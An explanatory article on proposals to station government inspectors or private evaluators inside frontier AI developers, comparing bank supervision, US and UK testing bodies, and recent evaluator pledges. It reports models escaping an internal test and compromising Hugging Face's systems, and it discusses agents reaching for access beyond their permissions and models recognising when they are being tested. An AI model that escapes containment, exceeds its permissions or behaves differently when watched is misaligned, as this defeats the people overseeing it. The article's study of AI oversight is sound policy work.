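# Embedded government inspectors at frontier AI developers

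## What embedded inspection means and how AI developers are overseen now

Embedded government inspectors are technical staff whom a government would station inside frontier AI developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. They would have standing access to training runs, internal evaluations and incident records, and would report what they find to a public agency. The idea comes from older industries such as US banking and nuclear power, where government examiners have long worked on site. It is still a proposal for AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let government staff test some of their models, mostly before release, but officials see little of what happens inside the companies while the models are being developed.

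### What defines an embedded inspector

Four features set embedded inspectors apart. They are public employees, so the company neither pays nor selects them. A government agency assigns each inspector to one company, where they stay long enough to learn how it works, including which teams run which tests, where the records are, and who makes the decisions. They have standing access, so they can look at systems and records and talk to staff on an ordinary working day without negotiating each request. They answer to the agency, which decides what to do about their findings. Most existing checks have only one or two of these features.

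In a pre-release test, a developer gives outside testers access to a version of a model, usually through an API (a connection that lets them send the model requests and receive its answers without holding a copy). The testers then measure what the model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Government staff sometimes run these tests and report to their agency, but they see very little of the company beyond the model.

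An audit examines the company within limits set in advance. A private firm usually checks a stated set of claims or duties at a scheduled time and then leaves. Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to have a yearly third-party audit of this kind.

Private embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to government inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers (the staff who study whether a model behaves as its developers intend). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since pledged to host such evaluators. An embedded evaluator may have the same access as a government inspector,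 but they differ in employer and legal footing. The evaluator works on terms the developer has agreed to, while an inspector with statutory authority could stay even if the developer disliked the findings.

Physical presence matters somewhat less than the word "embedded" suggests. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee. They prefer on-site work because it gives evaluators more context and quicker contact with staff, and keeps sensitive systems more secure.

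### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model starts with a training run, in which the developer passes very large amounts of text, code and other data through a network of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program repeatedly changes the weights so that the model predicts the data better. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks. This turns it into an assistant or an agent, which is a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out work in many steps.

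*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal oversight plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only the largest runs today reach the computing threshold.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Staff test checkpoints to see whether training is going well and whether the model has picked up dangerous abilities. These internal evaluations help the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The developer also needs to protect the weights throughout, because anyone who copies them has the model.

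Developers use a model in their own research, development and operations well before they release it, and sometimes without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. The model may write and run code on the company's machines, launch experiments and help build its successor, and it may have permissions that no customer's copy would have.

A test shortly before release therefore comes too late for some of the risks. A model can break out of a test environment or mislead its developers during training or internal use, before any outside tester sees it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ARI contends that internally deployed models have already reached dangerous capability thresholds before the public had access to them, so its plan counts internal use as deployment.

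Timing is the easier problem to fix. Developers could hand over checkpoints earlier, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR has already tested some developers' internal models. The harder problem is that a checkpoint behind an API is only one part of the system that creates the risk. Whether an internal agent does damage also depends on its permissions, whether the monitoring software raises an alarm, and whether anyone reads the alarm and acts, none of which an outside tester can see through an API.

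A tester also cannot tell from the model alone what the developer did about earlier results, or whether it ran the tests it promised. ARI therefore wants both model testing and examination of the company. This is a reason to give someone access to the inside of the company, but it does not by itself establish that this person should work for the government.

### The example of bank supervision

Much of the thinking about inspectors starts from how the United States oversees its largest banks. Three federal agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, examines nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve examines the parent companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examines most of the rest. Each very large bank has its own teams of examiners year-round, in some cases working from an office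 inside the bank. They read the risk reports that go to management and the board, question the people who run lending, trading and technology, sample loans, and check whether the bank's controls work as it claims. They occasionally review a single subject in depth, such as cyber security. If examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that management must correct. The agencies also give each bank a confidential rating, and US law bars banks and officials from disclosing most examination material without permission.

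This is supervision, meaning oversight that combines broad rights to non-public information with discretion over how to act on it. It appeals to people who write about AI because frontier development also involves a few very large firms, whose products change faster than regulators can write rules and whose internal records hold the best evidence of danger. ARI therefore asks for a dedicated federal team to examine each developer's safety practices, following the example of the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Other federal staff would test the models. Charnock and colleagues also cite banking, along with nuclear power and meat production, as an industry where on-site review is ordinary, but the evaluators they propose would be private, whereas bank examiners are public officials.

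### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

Governments currently have nothing like this access to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model, but governments elsewhere mostly depend on the developers' consent.

In the United States the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President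 Trump's preferred term for AI.

The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among them.

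NIST outlined what the agreements allow in its announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre can evaluate models before and after public release and carry out related research. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

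This is much more than an ordinary customer gets, but as NIST describes it, it is still access to models. The announcement includes no right to follow a training run, question staff or read incident records, and no provision for government employees to work inside a company. Developers also remain free to decide what to do about the results, since NIST presents any resulting product improvements as voluntary. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the centre presents itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator. NIST does use that phrase, but it also calls the centre's measurement work independent.

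The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press story published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

The American institute's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up in 2023, also under the name AI Safety Institute. It tests models before and after release by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access to them. In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute's larger budget pays for more testing, but the institute has no right to enter a company and stay there.

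### The June 2026 order on pre-release access

President Trump made pre-release access more formal on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

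Only cyber capability determines whether the order covers a model, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at guiding someone through making a pathogen could fall outside it. The 30-day access period runs up to the first release to partners, which leaves training and much internal deployment out of view unless the developer comes forward earlier. The order also bars reading its frontier-model section as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days of access, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal analysis that treats the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and others opposed to regulation.

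It is harder to know how the framework operates in practice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished it on schedule by 1 August. Semafor expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way. The White House briefed companies on 4 August but planned to give the details only to those taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

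ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials have more leverage than the June order gives them, and they are using it without public rules. Outsiders have not seen the framework, so they cannot check the claim against it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

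The force's remit is mostly advisory. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government's role should be. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those authorities include no federal statute giving an agency standing access to AI developers.

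At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force commissioned a study from the President's science advisers that includes "model control and accountability", according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the partisan outlet RedState. Clayton said the members also agreed on how to carry out the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

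Incident reporting is the part of this work closest to inspection. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton calls it a central priority, and the task force is considering whether to make it mandatory. He points to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. A reporting duty would help officials learn of such cases sooner, but only after the company had noticed them. An inspector with access to the test records might find cases the company had missed.

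No news report from October or early November 2026 describes a government employee stationed inside a frontier AI developer, and the reported remit of the Super Intelligence Force does not include such a placement. The government could conceivably have placed someone under the August framework without announcing it, but the order behind that framework covers access to models and does not provide for resident staff.

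The staff moves that journalists have reported are to the White House instead. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the change to give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

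## The case for government supervisors inside AI developers

A government that tests AI models by agreement learns only what the developer has agreed to show. Supporters of government supervision want public officials to have a legal right to inspect the company and enough discretion to act on what they find before anyone can write detailed rules. They disagree about whether this requires basing an official at the company's offices.

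### Oversight before the rules exist

Legislators usually regulate a dangerous activity by specifying what companies must and must not do. This is difficult for frontier AI, because nobody knows yet which practices will turn out to be dangerous, and the practices change within months. A strict rule could ban harmless work and still miss the dangerous work. If legislators wait until they know more, the public has to rely on the companies' judgement in the meantime.

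In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervision as a way to act during this period. He wants officials to have bank examiners' two powers, access and discretion. The officials could observe meetings and interview employees at all levels without opening a formal investigation, and they could respond to concerns first with informal advice.

Access to a developer's internal information would be of little use to officials who could not require changes, and officials with wide discretion would have to guess how to use it if they lacked that information.

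If a developer's monitoring software catches an internal coding agent trying to reach computers it has no permission to use, there may well be no rule that covers the case. A supervisor could ask who read the alarm and what they did about it, find out whether other developers had seen the same behaviour, and suggest tighter permissions. If the developer did nothing, the supervisor could press harder. If the alarm turned out to be trivial, the supervisor could drop the matter without creating a rule that every company would have to follow for years.

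Wills also thinks discretion gives companies a reason to be open, since those that volunteer information can hope for lighter oversight. He accepts that it may also leave companies unsure in advance what will satisfy a supervisor, and allow officials to act arbitrarily or become too deferential to the industry.

His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), therefore argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

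### Supervision as a condition of training

In Wills's legal design, a legislature would start by forbidding developers to carry out certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computation, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would not have to prove in advance that a particular model was safe.

Wills's design would strengthen the government's bargaining position. A company that dislikes the government's questions can currently stop cooperating, but under this design it would have to give up training frontier models if it refused supervision.

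Oversight would start fairly lightly. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would follow up on anything that worried them. At first, much of the benefit could come from supervisors spreading safety practices from one developer to the others. They would use stronger powers, up to withdrawing a licence, only if serious risks appeared. By then, they would understand how the companies work much better than they could have from published reports.

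Supervisors would also learn about new capabilities that a developer had not announced and how it was using its own models. This addresses the problem of internal deployment more directly than pre-release testing does. Wills wants someone acting for the public to be involved in decisions to deploy risky models, which companies now make under their own safety commitments.

In the United States the design would need a new statute, since the June 2026 order gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

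### Regulating the company instead of the model

A threshold based on computation is simple to state, but it may not catch the right developers for long. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced o1, which owed much of its ability to further training by trial and error and to computation used while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

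Even counting the computation is difficult. Training runs often fail and restart from a checkpoint, so a regulator has to decide whether to count the lost work. A developer may also use one model to generate training data for another, and the regulator has to decide whether to count that computation too. Whatever the regulator decides, companies will have a way to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the law's coverage on a characteristic of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, although they offer the figure only as an illustration. They expect lawmakers to find company spending easier to follow than the technical properties of models, and a high threshold would exempt start-ups.

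A deeper argument for embedded supervisors is that many risks do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each model could pass its own test even if the two were dangerous together. To notice this, someone has to look at how the company stores, combines and uses its models.

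Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because developers keep changing, running and relying on their models. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, but a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, prefers the comparison with drugs. The comparison matters because drug regulators concentrate on approving a product before sale, while bank supervisors watch the firm all year.

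Ball and Ramakrishnan do not call for resident inspectors. They describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, with measures such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board in between. They think some transparency requirements are justified but decline to endorse the rest, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. A reader could accept their whole argument and still support only regular disclosure.

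Their paper is more useful for deciding whom to supervise. Legislators could keep Wills's prohibition and apply it to companies above a spending threshold. ARI's plan already does this in part by combining a computing threshold with a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, many of the developers that matter will fall below a spending threshold.

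### Dedicated continuous supervision

A more demanding version of the idea is "dedicated continuous supervision". "Supervision" means the same here as it does for Wills, while "dedicated" and "continuous" describe how much attention each company gets.

Under continuous supervision, officials receive information all the time and in several forms. Large US banks send their supervisors some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Examiners also meet bank staff regularly and ask questions that a standard form would not cover, such as why a manager felt comfortable with a decision. An AI supervisor might receive automatic data from a developer's monitoring systems, talk to its safety staff every week and occasionally try to reproduce a surprising test result. ARI proposes a much more limited version that covers only the automation of AI research. Developers would file confidential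 reports each quarter and disclose material changes within four business days.

Dedicated supervision assigns particular officials to one company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Such a team gets to know the company's technology, habits and main decision-makers. The company also knows it will deal with the same people again, so it has more to lose by misleading them.

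One reason to embed supervisors is that companies can prepare for predictable checks. A developer that knows which tests an agency will run, and when, can do well on those tests while neglecting whatever they leave out. Preparing for an official who may ask for any document is much harder. It is unclear whether AI developers are more inclined to game the rules than other firms, but they have a lot of money at stake.

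Complexity is another reason to place supervisors inside AI developers. Large banks are hard for outsiders to understand, and an examiner who visits once a year would spend much of the visit catching up. AI developers are also large and complicated, and their own researchers do not fully understand their models.

The third reason is speed. Occasional inspection suits industries where danger is concentrated at a known moment, such as a product launch. Banks can get into trouble at any time, and so can AI developers that use powerful models internally. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, began in an internal test.

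This level of attention is expensive, so it makes sense only if an accident would be extremely damaging and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US companies at the AI frontier at five to ten, and narrower definitions give as few as three. Placing teams the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014 at five developers would take only 75 to 100 people in total, although finding that many with the right skills is a separate problem. Fees from the companies could pay for the teams, as they do in banking.

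The small number of companies is also a reason to use public staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan that relies on private assessors, a profession someone would have to build from scratch. It suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. If many more companies reached the frontier, a government would probably have to limit full supervision to the largest and supervise the others less closely.

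On this view, stationing supervisors permanently inside the company is a practical choice, and the system does not depend on it. Nuclear inspectors need to see pumps, valves and control rooms, but most of a bank's records are electronic. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station staff inside large banks, while British bank supervisors generally do not. AI supervisors could also do most of their work remotely. The main exception would be tests that need direct access to model weights, which supervisors could run at the developer's offices so that no copy leaves the building.

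Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of research on bank regulation, reports that on-site examinations and proximity make examiners' ratings more informative. This is some evidence for visits and good access to staff, but it does not show that examiners need to be there every day.

### Why the access should belong to public officials

A private evaluator with the same access could do much of this work. The case for public officials depends on who should hold the authority and whom the overseers should answer to.

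Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton School professors, published a commentary in the Wall Street Journal on 18 May. Conti-Brown also co-wrote a history of American bank supervision, which Yadav praises in *Futurizing Bank Supervision* for showing the daily work behind the rules. Three days later, a hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), quoted at length from an article by two unnamed Wharton professors, almost certainly the same commentary.

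The professors call bank supervision "the best framework" for overseeing the most advanced AI developers. They argue that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, that market discipline is too weak a safeguard for such important firms, and that a one-time approval would soon be out of date. They think frontier developers need similar treatment. They also see confidentiality as an advantage of supervision, because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish.

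They propose an agency that industry fees could fund. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, while the expert staff who make technical judgements would be protected from daily political pressure. A Plebe's Site replies that bank examiners missed elementary mistakes before the bank failures of 2023, and that officials leak secrets or lose them to foreign spies. These are serious objections, but the post offers no evidence that private overseers would do better.

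Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, comes closest to proposing fully embedded inspectors. In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), he calls for a team of technically trained supervisors to work alongside each frontier developer from the earliest stages of model design. A new AI supervision office would turn safety requirements into binding rules. The supervisors would also run an equivalent of bank stress tests, in which a developer's staff would have to show that they could override or shut down a system during an emergency such as an attack on the power grid. As with banks, the company would not see the scenario beforehand.

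Hughes also argues against leaving the job to private firms. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire federally accredited evaluators for continuous safety reviews. He sees in this arrangement the same conflict of interest that damaged credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid for the ratings. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if they need the developer's next contract. Paying supervisors a public salary removes that reason, though an offer of a better-paid job at the developer could also make them lenient.

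Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, distrusts self-policing more generally. In *Slippery slop*, she recalls that Meta began a series of self-governance measures around 2018, which she thinks were mainly meant to keep regulators away. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children. She asks lawmakers to consider "truly independent supervision", along with mandatory testing and breaking up the largest companies, but does not say where the supervisors should be based.

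If officials are going to intervene in AI releases anyway, it would be better for them to know the company well and act under a published law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, and calls on Congress to create a permanent expert agency. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* complains that the government seemed to "make up rules on the fly". Neither article proposes resident inspectors.

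### How far the comparison with other industries goes

Supporters often argue that AI developers should have close government supervision because banks and nuclear plants already do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because oversight may exist for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

Politics is one possible explanation. Nuclear accidents are dramatic and frighten the public, so governments may have supervised nuclear plants more heavily than a cost-benefit comparison would justify. Financial regulation also tends to follow disasters. Mint points out that the Federal Reserve was created after the Panic of 1907 and the Securities and Exchange Commission during the Great Depression. Institutions created in response to a crisis can still be good, but their existence is not evidence that they are.

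The results in banking are also in dispute. In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) cites research that banks under more oversight are safer and just as profitable, but he is a Federal Reserve governor defending his own institution's work. Tarullo (2026), a former governor, starts *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* from the 2023 failures of three supervised banks, which were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets.

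Like the older industries, AI has few companies and changes quickly, but it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that an AI accident could cost as much as a banking crisis. AI also lacks the agreed ways to measure risk that banking and nuclear supervisors have. Supporters see this as another reason to prefer discretion over fixed rules, but it also gives supervisors less to base their discretion on.

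The older industries show that governments can give officials broad access to a few large, secretive companies for decades while the companies continue doing business. Whether AI developers need such supervision depends mostly on evidence about AI, especially about the risks that arise during training and internal use.

Showing that government supervision is feasible also does not meet the first condition of Wills's test, that no other kind of regulation would work. A private evaluator with the same access might see just as much, and a statute could require developers to grant that access. Hughes's objection about who hires the evaluators is strong against the Frontier Act, but it would be much weaker if the government chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the industry.

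## The case for private evaluators inside the companies

Some people who want outsiders inside AI developers would prefer them to come from specialist organisations such as METR rather than from government. Officials would then rely on these organisations' findings. People who hold this view largely agree with supporters of supervision about the risks of training and internal use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is one of these organisations. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as ARI does, that testing only the finished model comes too late for some risks. It adds that a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, called "evaluation awareness", makes good behaviour in a final test less reassuring. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor seven weeks later.

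### Leicht's four reasons

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries that AI companies now move faster than the government can follow. He expects that after the next incident, someone in the White House will want to send people into the company. Without a good way to do that, officials might impose export controls again or send in the National Security Agency. He would rather they called on outside evaluators to investigate incidents. The evaluators would also keep a few people permanently inside each developer to read internal messages, look through logs and question executives.

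His first reason is talent. He thinks the US government lacks the staff for this work, although the National Security Agency can run some evaluations and the Commerce Department's testing centre has good people. Evaluation organisations already lead the field and can hire quickly.

He also expects the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and Commerce to keep fighting over who runs AI policy. If one department built a team of inspectors and another then took charge, the first might be reluctant to hand over its experts. An outside organisation could work for whichever department was in charge. Senior officials reportedly moved from the testing centre to the White House in October, which shows how quickly responsibilities can shift.

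Private evaluators also have the advantage of rapport with the companies' staff. They know the people and the jargon, and can tell a joke from a serious remark. Leicht predicts that a safety team's chat channel would go quiet if government staff joined it.

Finally, he thinks embedding is too intrusive for the government to do itself. He points to the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside Chinese companies, which he says Americans rightly dislike. Private evaluators would put some distance between the government's chain of command and the people with deep access to important companies.

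The argument about turf wars is hard to answer while no statute puts one agency in charge. The argument about talent applies to the government as it is now, which higher pay or a new agency could change. Leicht's prediction about rapport is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. If staff relax around evaluators because they share a social circle, the evaluators may also find it harder to criticise the staff.

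### How officials would use the evaluators

Leicht's evaluators would have little power of their own. Anything beyond gathering information would need a separate government decision. If something went wrong, the national cyber director could tell Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to let the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack look into it. If the White House wanted to know about a developer's safety practices, it could ask the evaluator already inside. Evaluators who saw a serious danger could call an official with the power to intervene.

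He would prefer a statute but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. He expects the companies to comply anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic will not want to endanger their stock market listings by suing, and Meta and xAI will not want to damage their relations with the administration. He admits that this way of governing is "not precisely constitutional".

The government could later formalize the arrangement through written agreements and contracts with the evaluators, or through an industry body that sets standards and appoints them. Congress could eventually pass a law, perhaps based on the Frontier Act. Leicht leaves open whether the evaluators should then remain private or become part of the government.

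Leicht's argument about distance is weaker if the White House can direct an evaluator informally by telephone, because it then gets much of what an inspector would give it, without a statute that limits what officials may ask for or why. A company could more easily challenge an inspector who exceeded a published legal power than an informal request made by phone. Leicht concedes that his plan replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another, but still thinks it is the best available option.

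### The design proposed by Charnock and colleagues

Leicht says little about how evaluators would work from day to day. Charnock and colleagues provide much of the missing detail in seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins, with a range of options for each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at first, and other areas later |
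| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after set events or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
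| What terms apply? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board, then the government if those fail |

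They prefer continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly. A permanent team can check whether a repair still works a month later. It also saves time after an incident, because the evaluators already know the systems and have signed the legal agreements. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety organisation, had only six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

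Evaluators could ask for anything beyond their normal access, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. The developer would see each report before publication but could remove only sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the removed material affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

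Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious problems to officials only when the company's own procedures have failed, and they reserve even this for when the practice has matured. Under Wills's supervision, an official could intervene as soon as a worrying fact came to light. With private evaluators, the company's managers and directors would have the first chance to respond, and officials might learn of the problem from the next quarterly report.

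To ease developers' legal worries, they suggest that a contract could even let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would undermine the design, because a developer would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were worst.

They also see a problem with relying on companies to volunteer. A developer that invites evaluators in may end up with embarrassing reports and documents that a court can demand, while a competitor that refuses avoids both. This is a good argument for requiring assessments by law, although they want companies to begin voluntarily now.

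Miles Brundage and colleagues made a related proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Independent auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

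Their highest level goes well beyond an ordinary audit and has much in common with continuous embedded assessment. The main difference is that the levels indicate how much confidence outsiders should have in an audit, whereas Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what evaluators should do once inside. A common scale would be useful now that developers offer very different terms under the same name.

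### The pledges and the first evaluators

In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators. Altman made a similar promise the same day, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

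On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would test models and safeguards and assess alignment, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

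On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, backs these conditions. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the rules on conflicts of interest, which say that AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The conditions also include broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The letter had more than 200 signatures by October.

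Accenture seems to fall short of the rule on other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, are easier to meet. The criteria are that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet them and still have a valuable client to protect.

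METR is further removed from Anthropic's business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access, with no veto over publication of risk analysis"). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

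Faculty does not appear to have published anything from inside Anthropic by the end of November. METR published a report on Anthropic that month, but one of the company's founders described it as separate from the embedded programme.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators can do little for the public if the developer decides what they may say. Amodei promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened.

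Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

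OpenAI's earlier contracts were more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research tested its internal monitoring in July and August and gave the company a 61-page report. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more transparency in future.

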